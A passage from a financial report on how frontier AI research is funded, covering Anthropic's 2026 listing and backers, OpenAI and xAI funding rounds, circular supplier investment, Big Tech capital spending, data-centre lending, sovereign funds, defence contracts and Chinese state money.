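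The operating result is the better guide to whether customers cover the cost of the business. The charge still reflects a real cost to earlier shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company after lenders swap their notes for shares, but the swap doesn't reduce what Anthropic can spend on research.

### Anthropic's early investors, Amazon and Google

Anthropic raised its first $124 million in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (Sacra). Tallinn and Moskovitz have both given large sums to work on the dangers of AI, so they probably cared about more than financial return.

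Later investors were more conventional. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion. Augment counts $15 billion of the May round as money that cloud companies had already promised. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, the venture firm Menlo Ventures invested about $1 billion from 2023 onwards, and its stake had grown to $14 billion before the listing. That gain didn't depend on achieving AGI, because it came from sales of current models and other investors' hopes for the next ones.

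Amazon and Google became Anthropic's largest shareholders. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports from the prospectus that Amazon had invested $13 billion since 2023. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon's quarterly accounts list $18 billion. Amazon has separately promised Anthropic up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion. One instalment would explain the whole difference, though neither company appears to have confirmed this.

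Amazon's agreement with Anthropic caps its stake at 12%, but after the listing Amazon held 14.7% of the existing shares, and Google held 13.7%. Amazon would be within the cap if the cap also counts shares that Anthropic may issue later, for example to employees. The $1.5 trillion valuation includes those shares and implies about 18 billion in all, and Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are less than 11% of that total.

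Amazon and Google both attached conditions to their funding. Amazon releases its $15 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Paying in stages lowers the potential return both companies need to justify investing. Because Google's targets are for revenue, a research breakthrough towards AGI would help Anthropic meet them only if it increased sales.

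### The November listing

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 956.4 million new shares at $83 each for $79.4 billion, and its seven founders sold 23.6 million of their own for about $2 billion. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale.

Headlines gave the total as $107.3 billion, but $2 billion of that went to the founders, and Anthropic expected to receive about $104.8 billion after fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). The company plans to spend the money on compute, staff, running costs and taxes on employees' shares.

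Nearly all the companies in the placement supply Anthropic, directly or through another company. The table combines Observer's list of buyers with the contracts reported by Tom's Hardware and Sacra.

| Buyer | Shares bought | What Anthropic buys from it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | Cloud computing worth at least $121.3 billion |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | Chips, mostly through companies that rent them out |
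| AMD | $2.5 billion | Chips expected to cost more than $20 billion |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | Cloud computing worth at least $44.9 billion |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | Leases on Google-designed chips worth about $161.2 billion |
| Micron | $1 billion | Memory for AI chips, indirectly |
| TSMC | $0.5 billion | Manufacture of the chips that others design |

Some of this money had already been promised. Google's purchase reduced what it still owed Anthropic under an earlier agreement, and AMD's purchase counted towards a previous promise.

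Ordinary investors wanted nearly seven times as many shares as were on sale, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17%. Buyers accepted little control over the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the general votes, and a trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. The technology companies' shares carry no votes.

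At $83 a share, investors valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. At a 15% margin, that revenue would yield an adjusted profit of about $10 billion a year, so the valuation was almost 150 times annual profit. Buyers must expect profits to grow many times over, but this doesn't show that they expect AGI, because Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was already 13 times that of a year earlier. Anthropic did tell them that it was aiming beyond ordinary software. thezvi reads "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as the core of its business plan, and notes its claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, quotes its promise of "an age of miracles" and its warning of "existential risks to society" from the same document.

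### OpenAI

OpenAI depends much more on its investors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public and that the Financial Times verified them. They show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, which is also one of its largest shareholders. The net loss was larger, at $60.4 billion, probably for reasons like Anthropic's.

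Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that OpenAI's revenue rose about 50% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, while its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. These figures are unaudited and come from OpenAI's documents for investors, which the Wall Street Journal saw. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion in employee pay in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

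Dividing revenue by operating costs shows how much of each laboratory's spending customers covered. For OpenAI's third quarter, the calculation adds share-based pay back in to make the two companies roughly comparable.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11% | 36% | 97% |
| OpenAI | Not available | 38% | 43% |

Anthropic and OpenAI were in nearly the same position in 2025. Since then, Anthropic's revenue from customers has grown to cover almost all of its costs. OpenAI's costs are growing quickly, and its revenue covers only a slightly larger share of them than before. Investors funded more than half of what OpenAI spent last quarter.

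Businesses now supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue, after sales to them doubled in the third quarter, according to Greg Brockman in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reported that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying users, or 8.5% of its weekly users. If consumers supply less than half of $10 billion in quarterly revenue, OpenAI takes in an average of less than $17 a month per paying user, even including the advertising it has started to sell.

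In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, a kind of run rate, near $70 billion, a widely reported figure that doesn't fit these numbers. It would mean sales of about $5.8 billion in September alone, leaving only $4.2 billion of the quarter's revenue for July and August together. OpenAI would then have earned slightly less per month in July and August than in the spring, which is implausible for a company growing this fast. The $70 billion may include contracts that customers had signed but not yet begun to pay for, so the quarterly revenue is the safer figure.

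OpenAI seems to divide its compute much as Anthropic does. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent roughly $2 billion on serving users in 2024, compared with about $5 billion on research and training, so research took about 70%. That estimate is two years old, and serving may take a larger share now that more than a billion people use ChatGPT.

In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Together they committed 90% of the round, and Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell computing to AI laboratories, committed about two-thirds. At the third quarter's rate of loss, $122 billion would last a little under three years, though this is only a rough guide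 because a company's loss differs from the cash it uses.

OpenAI went back to investors in the autumn and found them less eager. It first hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, or $1.5 trillion according to two investors quoted in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), but then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. By 6 November it had received $11 billion at $1.25 trillion from investors including SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. In mid-November CNBC's sources put the total at $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Bloomberg's sources had expected the remaining commitments within weeks, so the round may have ended somewhat larger, but still well short of $30 billion. OpenAI now plans to list its shares in 2027.

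### xAI

xAI's last round of private funding raised $20 billion. Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, put in $3 billion and became a significant minority shareholder, and its stake was due to become SpaceX shares after the merger (Nairametrics). SpaceX then listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion.

Reports of how much SpaceX raised range from $75 billion to $86 billion. The banks that run a listing usually have the right to buy extra shares equal to about 15% of the original sale. Adding 15% to $75 billion gives about $86 billion, so the larger figure probably includes those extra shares. Anthropic gave its banks the same right, so $75 billion is the fair comparison with Anthropic's $81.3 billion.

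SpaceX's new shareholders bought into rockets, satellites and an AI laboratory, xAI, together, so the total they paid doesn't show how much they were willing to pay for the laboratory. xAI's funding now depends on how SpaceX divides its money. A rocket business can support AI research as a hedge fund supported DeepSeek's, but SpaceX also needs capital for its own expensive projects.

SpaceX also has AI income from Anthropic, which has agreed to rent Nvidia chips from it for up to $120.5 billion into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity (Tom's Hardware). Two years of that rent would equal what SpaceX raised in its listing. Companies that pay for Claude may therefore be helping to finance one of Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic can leave the deal on 90 days' notice once the first periods end in January and March 2027, so SpaceX can't count on the full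 amount.

In October 2025 Bloomberg reported plans for a separate company that would raise about $20 billion, in addition to xAI's own $20 billion funding round, to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for five years. About $7.5 billion would come from investors, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia, and up to $12.5 billion from lenders.

### The sources compared

The table uses the latest available figure for each source of money. Investors in a private funding round sometimes include suppliers whose share isn't public, so "up to" marks sums that may overlap with the row below.

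| Source | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | $33.2 billion, first nine months of 2026 (filed, unaudited) | $13.1 billion in 2025 (leaked audited accounts); $10 billion, third quarter of 2026 (company-stated) | Up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic to SpaceX into 2029 (filed by Anthropic) |
| Equity investors | $79.4 billion in the November 2026 listing; up to $80 billion in private rounds in February and May | Up to $42 billion in March 2026; about $15 billion in the autumn (unnamed sources) | Up to $20 billion before the merger; an unknown part of SpaceX's $75 billion |
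| Suppliers who also invest | $26 billion in November 2026; $13 billion to $18 billion from Amazon since 2023 | $80 billion promised by Amazon and Nvidia in March 2026 | Up to $2 billion from Nvidia for the company that owns its chips (unnamed sources) |
| Lenders | Up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $15 billion from Amazon and $10 billion from Google | Mainly indirect, through companies that borrow to build its data centres | Up to $12.5 billion for the company that owns its chips (unnamed sources) |

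Forlini reports that Google could lend $20 billion. The table lists $10 billion because, under the terms NDTV Profit describes, Google's purchase of shares in November reduced that amount by $10 billion.

### Money that goes round

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Amazon's dealings with Anthropic show how the money moves:

1. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion, can invest another $20 billion, and has promised up to $15 billion in financing.
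2. Anthropic has promised Amazon's cloud business at least $110 billion by April 2036. If it uses less, it must still pay the difference.
3. Amazon also sells Claude to its own cloud customers. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and the cloud companies take a share.
4. Amazon counts Anthropic's payments as cloud revenue. It also owns Anthropic shares worth about $159 billion at the listing price, which rise in value if investors think Anthropic is growing.

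Critics worry that such a loop can make demand look larger than it is. If only Amazon's own money paid for its cloud services, its cloud sales would be no sign that anyone wanted AI. But even if Amazon provided the full $48 billion and Anthropic spent all of it with Amazon, Anthropic would still have to find $62 billion elsewhere, most of it from customers.

Comparing customers' payments with the compute bill is more informative than measuring the size of the loop. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was half of its compute cost, so investors, some of them suppliers, were paying for much of the compute. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was 1.7 times its compute cost, so it could pay its suppliers without their investment. OpenAI still can't cover its costs from sales, and two-thirds of its March funding round came from suppliers. If Amazon and Nvidia did not invest again,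 OpenAI would have to find other investors or cut its research, and Nvidia would probably sell less to OpenAI.

Suppliers also need a smaller reward from AI research than other investors do. Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a laboratory that has a 10% chance of success, and the laboratory spends the money on the company's chips. An ordinary investor would need a payoff above $100 billion. If the chip company makes 70 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, it gets $7 billion back immediately, so it risks only $3 billion and needs a payoff above $30 billion. This works only if the company could not otherwise have sold the chips, either to the laboratory or to someone else. While chips are scarce, the advantage is smaller because other buyers are waiting.

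The technology companies that fund the laboratories may care more about selling chips and cloud services now than about AGI. The claim that AGI research needs a large financial incentive assumes that investors expect a large profit from AGI, but some of the largest investors in AI research can profit without it.

### Chips bought with borrowed money

A laboratory can also get compute without raising the money itself. A separate company borrows most of the money to buy the chips and rents them to the laboratory for several years. The lender relies on the rent for repayment and can usually seize the chips if the rent stops. The planned deal for xAI's chips works this way.

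A company that borrows to buy chips and rents them to a laboratory may not earn enough to cover the loan if the laboratory leaves early. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips with $2 billion of its own money and an $8 billion loan at 9%, repaid in equal instalments over five years. Its loan payments are about $2.06 billion a year. If the laboratory pays $2.6 billion a year in rent, the company keeps $540 million before other costs. Suppose the laboratory then leaves after two years, when the company still owes $5.2 billion. If newer chips have made the old ones less attractive and the next tenant pays 30% less, the rent is $1.82 billion a year, which is less than the loan payments.

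Lenders in these deals are betting that a laboratory will still be paying rent in five years, or that someone else will want the old chips. At best they are repaid in full with interest, even if the laboratory builds AGI, so they have little reason to care how large the eventual profit might be, as long as the laboratory survives.

In Anthropic's arrangement with Broadcom, the supplier is also the lender. Broadcom leases Google-designed chips to Anthropic, which can pay up to $42 billion of the rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes charge 9% interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash (Rijo). If Anthropic used the full $42 billion at the start and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Broadcom would record sales of computing equipment but wait years for much of the money.

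This borrowing also makes the operating result harder to interpret. Rent that Anthropic pays with notes counts as a cost but uses no cash, so its cash flow can look healthier than its business while its debt grows.

OpenAI's partners have borrowed larger sums on its behalf. The Financial Times estimated in November 2025 that companies tied to OpenAI had taken on, or were arranging, close to $100 billion in debt for its data centres and related investments. OpenAI does not owe that money directly, but many of those companies need its payments to repay their loans.

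Contract terms determine who loses money if a laboratory's sales disappoint. Anthropic must pay Amazon for at least $110 billion of cloud services whether it uses them or not, so Anthropic carries most of that risk. It has also agreed to about $41.3 billion of capacity from Lambda, which rents out Nvidia chips, but either side can cancel $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on the building in time. If that part were cancelled, Lambda and its backers would have to find another customer for any chips they had already bought.

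## Who pays elsewhere: technology companies, lenders and governments

Much of the money spent on AI never passes through an independent laboratory. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on capital expenditure, meaning long-lived assets such as chips and data centres, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is about eleven times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of the planned spending supports frontier research.

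### What the four companies spend

| | 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of October | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Total | $409 billion | $720–740 billion | $210 billion |

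All of these are company figures. Fitzgerald collected the plans and most of the quarterly numbers, and the Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported Microsoft's quarterly figure. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so its plan may not cover the same months as the others'. D'Innocenzio (2026) points out in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's total also includes spending on robots and satellites.

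The four companies plan to spend nearly 80% more in 2026 than they did in 2025. Their plans have grown since February, when they expected to spend about $650 billion. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Bank of America forecasts up to $1.16 trillion for the largest cloud companies, according to the Italian news report *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026).

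### Cash, bonds and new shares

A company can report a large profit while it runs short of cash, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on computing infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. Alphabet has to pay all $51.4 billion at the start, but the purchases would reduce its profit by only about $1.6 billion a quarter if they followed that split and the data centres lasted 25 years.

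Operating cash flow, the cash a company's ordinary business brings in, is therefore a better guide than profit to what the company can afford.

| | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, third quarter of 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | 94% |
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | 82% |
| Amazon, year to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | 80% |

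The figures come from Meta (2026), IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) and Amazon (2026). Alphabet would have covered 92% if it had not paid a $5.2 billion European fine. Microsoft was the exception, with $18.6 billion left after paying for its equipment.

Shortfalls on this scale are new. Over the year to September, the four companies together had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, down from $209 billion a year earlier, because surpluses at the others outweighed Amazon's deficit. Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to spend about $163 billion more than they bring in during 2027. If that happens, outside money would pay for roughly a seventh of their capital expenditure, and their existing businesses would pay for the rest.

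The companies are raising more than they immediately need. In the third quarter Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in, but it sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares, and it had $265 billion in cash and securities. It may be raising money partly to cover its spending in the fourth quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that Alphabet must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion that quarter to meet its plan.

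Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle raised $255 billion from bonds and shares in 2026 up to about 10 June, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). That was more than twice what they raised in all of 2025. LaC News24 reports that the same five companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months. The totals overlap.

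The companies have also promised to spend far more. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports the same total, $1.08 trillion, from Alphabet's quarterly filing, with payments running past 2031. Meta has promised about $825 billion. If demand for AI fell, the companies would have to renegotiate these contracts or find another use for what they had bought.

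### Meta's share sale

Headlines in October reported that Meta was raising $97.5 billion by selling shares. Most of that money hasn't arrived, and some of it may never do so. The total has three parts, which Meta (2026) set out when it launched the sale on 26 October and Meta revised the same day:

- Meta sold $12.5 billion of convertible preferred shares, for which it gets the cash soon.
- It sold $25 billion of ordinary shares at $625 each through a forward sale. Banks sell borrowed shares to investors now, and Meta receives the money when it delivers new shares, by 19 November 2027 at the latest.
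- It plans to sell about $60 billion of non-voting shares gradually on the stock market from 2027. It has made no agreement to do so and could change the amount.

The preferred shares pay 6.5% a year, about $812 million in total, until August 2029, when they turn into ordinary shares. For each $1,000 invested, the buyer will get 1.6 shares if Meta's share price is $625 or less, 1.362 shares if it is about $734 or more, and $1,000 worth of shares if it is in between. Buyers therefore take the loss if the price falls and miss the first part of any rise, and the 6.5% compensates them for this.

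Meta's operations brought in $97 billion in the first nine months of 2026, enough to cover its $86 billion of capital expenditure. The share sale prepares for the fourth quarter, when Meta's plan implies $49 billion to $59 billion of spending, and for the years after that. Reuters' *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to buy $3 billion of the shares and that AMD and Broadcom were also interested. Like the chip companies that bought shares in Anthropic, they would be helping to finance a customer.

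Meta's board created the non-voting shares partly so that Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes, could raise money and stay in charge. As with SpaceX's listing, investors bought an established business and an AI laboratory together, so the sale is weak evidence of how much they would pay for AGI research on its own.

### Why most of this is not research money

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing to other companies. In the third quarter their cloud businesses took in $46.0 billion, $30.7 billion and $33.2 billion respectively, and each grew by at least 39% in a year. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that most of the company's $220 billion in spending would go to its cloud business. Banks that store records with Amazon and shops that run their websites there use some of the new capacity. Many of the new AI chips run finished models for customers.

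Other companies use some of the capacity for research. When Anthropic trains a model in a Google data centre, Google records the building and chips as capital expenditure, and Anthropic records the rent as a cost. Meta has no cloud business of comparable size. It uses much of its equipment to choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram.

The companies' research and development budgets are another possible guide, but they include too much of some things and too little of others.

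| | Stated budget | Some of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | Over $100 billion, as "technology and infrastructure" | Product development, and much of the cost of running its computers |
| Alphabet, 2025 | $61 billion | Gemini models, Search, YouTube, self-driving cars |
| Meta, 2025 | $57 billion | AI models, social media apps, virtual-reality headsets |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | $32 billion | Windows, Office, cloud software, games |

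Most of these budgets pay for engineers who improve ordinary products. They leave out the purchase price of chips, because a research department's accounts include only a yearly charge for the equipment it uses. They also leave out investments in other laboratories, such as Microsoft's in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic.

Alphabet doesn't publish a budget for Google DeepMind. The nearest figure is the loss of about $10.5 billion in 2024 from "Alphabet-level activities", a category that includes the development of its general AI models. The category also includes legal and office costs unrelated to AI, so the figure is a poor substitute for a budget. Still, it suggests that Google's frontier research cost roughly as much as OpenAI's that year, and much less than Alphabet's $49 billion research budget.

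### Search and advertising as a subsidy

Google DeepMind depended for years on cross-subsidy, the use of one business's profits to cover another's losses. Its British accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind's only significant customer was Alphabet, so Google's advertisers were in effect paying for research into general intelligence.

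Advertising could support far more research than that. Alphabet's net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was $26.2 billion, or about $105 billion a year. A second research programme with a compute budget as large as OpenAI's $50 billion would use about half of this profit. Alphabet could afford it even if AI never earned anything, as long as its existing businesses stayed profitable and its shareholders accepted the expense.

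Google now earns some return on its AI spending through its cloud business, which made an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the third quarter, more than three times what it made a year earlier. Meta relies much more heavily on advertising. It told investors that AI already brings in substantial advertising revenue by improving recommendations, but that its frontier models will take longer to pay off. Muse, its new AI assistant, is so expensive to run that Meta must make it more than ten times as cost-efficient and sell much more through it before it can make a profit.

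Whether this is evidence against the need for a large reward depends on why the companies spend the money. Defending advertising income is a financial motive even if AGI never earns anything, but it gives Google no reason to go beyond its rivals' models. If Google does research beyond that point, either it expects to profit from more general systems or its leaders want to build them for other reasons.

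Shareholders limit the subsidy. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day in October, after its growth disappointed investors. AI features in Google's search results contributed to the loss by making search less profitable. Amazon's shares fell 7% after its results, and Meta's fell 10% within about a week. Unhappy shareholders can sell, but they can't force Alphabet or Meta to end the subsidy, because the founders control most of the votes. Amazon and Microsoft don't have founders with that kind of control.

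Cross-subsidies also expose research at different companies to the same financial risk. An advertising slump would reduce what Google and Meta could spend on AI at about the same time, whatever their researchers had achieved.

### Lenders to data centres

When Alphabet sells bonds, investors are lending to the whole company, which will repay them from search advertising if AI disappoints. Loans that depend on one building or one batch of chips are riskier. Banks make some of these loans, and many others come from private-credit funds, which collect money from insurers, pension funds and wealthy people and lend it directly to companies.

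The investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast in July 2025 that the world would spend $2.9 trillion on data centres from 2025 to 2028. It expected technology companies to pay for about half of this from their own cash, and private-credit lenders to supply $800 billion. The companies have since raised their spending plans considerably, so lenders may be supplying more than Morgan Stanley expected. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimated in January 2026 that private-credit loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion.

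William Blair, an investment bank, explains that investors who finance data centres and power supplies are betting on demand for AI in general, and don't need any particular model to succeed. Deals for chips are similar. In October SpaceX announced that an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo would buy chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX, with payments of about $40 billion excluding interest (Reuters). Apollo's investors will be repaid if SpaceX pays its rent, whether the money comes from rockets or AI.

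Who loses money if demand falls short depends on how the builder financed the data centre. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and lenders supply $8 billion of that. The tenant leaves before the loan is repaid, and the building and its chips are then worth only $5 billion.

| Arrangement | Owners lose | Lenders lose | Tenant loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate company owns it, with no guarantee | $2 billion | $3 billion | Nothing |
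| A separate company owns it, and the tenant guarantees its value up to $2 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| A technology company owns and uses it, and sold ordinary bonds to pay for it | $5 billion | Nothing, unless the company fails | No separate tenant |

Meta's data centre in Louisiana resembles the second arrangement. Under an agreement from October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the project and Meta owns 20%. Meta's first lease lasts four years. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years, it may have to make up part of any fall in the site's value, up to a limit. This project and a similar one in Texas are together expected to cost $41 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Meta has promised a fifth of that, about $8 billion, so other owners and lenders must provide about $33 billion.

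S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) warns that such arrangements create large obligations that don't appear as ordinary debt in a company's accounts. If the chips stopped earning enough to cover the payments, borrowers might have to sell shares cheaply or merge with a competitor. William Blair adds that investors have recently been asking private-credit funds for their money back, which could make new loans harder to get.

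Research could therefore slow for reasons unrelated to AGI. A laboratory that rents its chips needs somebody to finance the next data centre, and a rise in interest rates could stop that data centre from being built even if the laboratory's own investors remained as hopeful.

### Sovereign wealth funds and other state investors

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund owned by a state. Singapore's GIC helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, and Abu Dhabi's MGX, which has also backed OpenAI, was among the main investors. The Qatar Investment Authority invested in Anthropic in 2025 and in xAI's $20 billion round. Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns, put $3 billion into xAI.

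The investors rarely publish the size of their stakes, so no total is available. One of the larger reported sums is the $7 billion that MGX was expected to put into Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Together with Humain's $3 billion, that would be about 1.4% of the four technology companies' planned capital expenditure for 2026. State investors matter more in the independent laboratories' funding rounds than in the industry as a whole.

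William Blair describes sovereign wealth funds as patient investors that consider national and economic goals as well as financial return. If an investment in a laboratory also brought data centres and chips to its territory, a Gulf state that depends on oil might accept a lower return than an ordinary investor would, but it's hard to tell how much lower. The funds in the February round bought the same kind of stake as private investors did.

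In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf. He thought at least $100 billion was available there and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. Sixteen months later, Anthropic raised about $100 billion in a single share listing. Gulf money may still have mattered before then, when the company was spending far more than it earned, but it no longer looks essential.

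Governments have put larger sums into chip makers. The United States paid $8.9 billion for a 9.9% stake in Intel in 2025, according to S&P Global. The same report gives much smaller figures for national AI programmes, about $390 million in South Korea and $1.25 billion in India. Each is less than the four technology companies together spend in a day.

### Defence contracts

The US Department of Defense gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same limit in July. Anthropic's customers now pay it $200 million in just over a day. The four contracts are together worth at most $800 million, which is 1.6% of what OpenAI alone expected to spend on compute in 2026.

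The department's total AI budget is larger, but most of it goes to other work. For the 2026 financial year it asked Congress for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems, mainly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. These are narrow systems as this report uses the term, and traditional defence companies build many of them.

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, but the declaration also threatened its sales to private companies that work for the military. So a government can influence a laboratory through regulations and the government's other suppliers, even if it pays for little of the research. The size of defence contracts therefore probably understates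 how much governments could affect the direction of AGI research.

### State money in China

The Chinese state pays for a larger share of its country's AI spending. Bank of America forecast in June 2025 that China would invest 600 billion to 700 billion yuan ($84 billion to $98 billion) in AI that year, with about 400 billion yuan coming from the government and much less from the large internet companies. If the forecast was right, the state paid for around 60% of Chinese AI investment, though "government" probably includes state-owned telephone companies that run data centres as a business.

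Much of the Chinese state's money goes to chip making and other supporting industries. The third phase of China's national chip fund, from 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). A separate national fund for AI, from January 2025, has 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Alibaba, a private internet company, promised in February 2025 to spend more than six times as much as the AI fund has on cloud computing and AI over three years.

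DeepSeek's second funding round is the clearest recent case of state money in a Chinese frontier laboratory. State investors supplied more than a fifth of about $16 billion, or at least $3 billion, which is as much as Humain put into xAI. State money came too late to explain DeepSeek's early successes, but it may affect what the company does next, for example by encouraging it to use Chinese chips.

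China's state funds have more reason than private investors to support research that may not make a profit, because the government wants to rely less on American technology. But it can reach that goal with chips and models that are good enough for Chinese companies to use, so that goal gives it a reason to pay for an AI industry and only indirectly for AGI.

### The sources ranked

The ranking below runs from the largest source to the smallest and includes the funding of the independent laboratories for comparison.

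| Source | Amount | Period and status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The four technology companies' own cash | Most of $515 billion of capital expenditure | January to September 2026, from company results |
| 2. Investors in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | About $350 billion, some of it only promised | January to November 2026, partly from unnamed sources |
| 3. Buyers of technology companies' bonds | $218 billion | January to September 2026, press report; includes Oracle |
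| 4. Buyers of new Alphabet and Meta shares | Up to $122 billion | Plans announced by October 2026, without Meta's later $60 billion |
| 5. Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI | About $50 billion | January to September 2026, unaudited; without OpenAI's first quarter |
| 6. State investors in laboratories | At least $6 billion where amounts are known | Humain and DeepSeek's state investors, 2026, press reports |
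| 7. US defence contracts with laboratories | Up to $0.8 billion | Limits set in 2025 |

The table leaves out private credit because the $200 billion estimate is the total owed at one date and can't be compared with money raised during a year. If it could be included, it would probably rank third or fourth.

Customers rank fifth in this table, but they would rank higher by contribution to frontier research. Their payments covered nearly all of Anthropic's research in 2026, while most of the money in the first row went to capacity for other uses. State investors would also rank higher if the funds published the size of their stakes.

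Adding the rows would count some dollars several times. Suppose Google borrows $10 billion by selling bonds and uses it to buy shares in Anthropic. Anthropic pays the $10 billion back to Google for cloud computing, and Google spends it on chips. The table would show $10 billion from buyers of bonds, $10 billion from investors in laboratories and $10 billion of Google's own cash, although outsiders supplied only the first $10 billion. Future commitments have the same problem. Google may have promised to buy the chips because Anthropic promised to pay it for computing.

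## What universities and public programmes can still fund

Universities and public science agencies spend too little on frontier models to be among their main funders. But they support the largest group of AI researchers whose funders expect no profit. If research towards AGI can advance without a large financial reward, some of that progress should be visible in these researchers' work.

### Who builds the notable models

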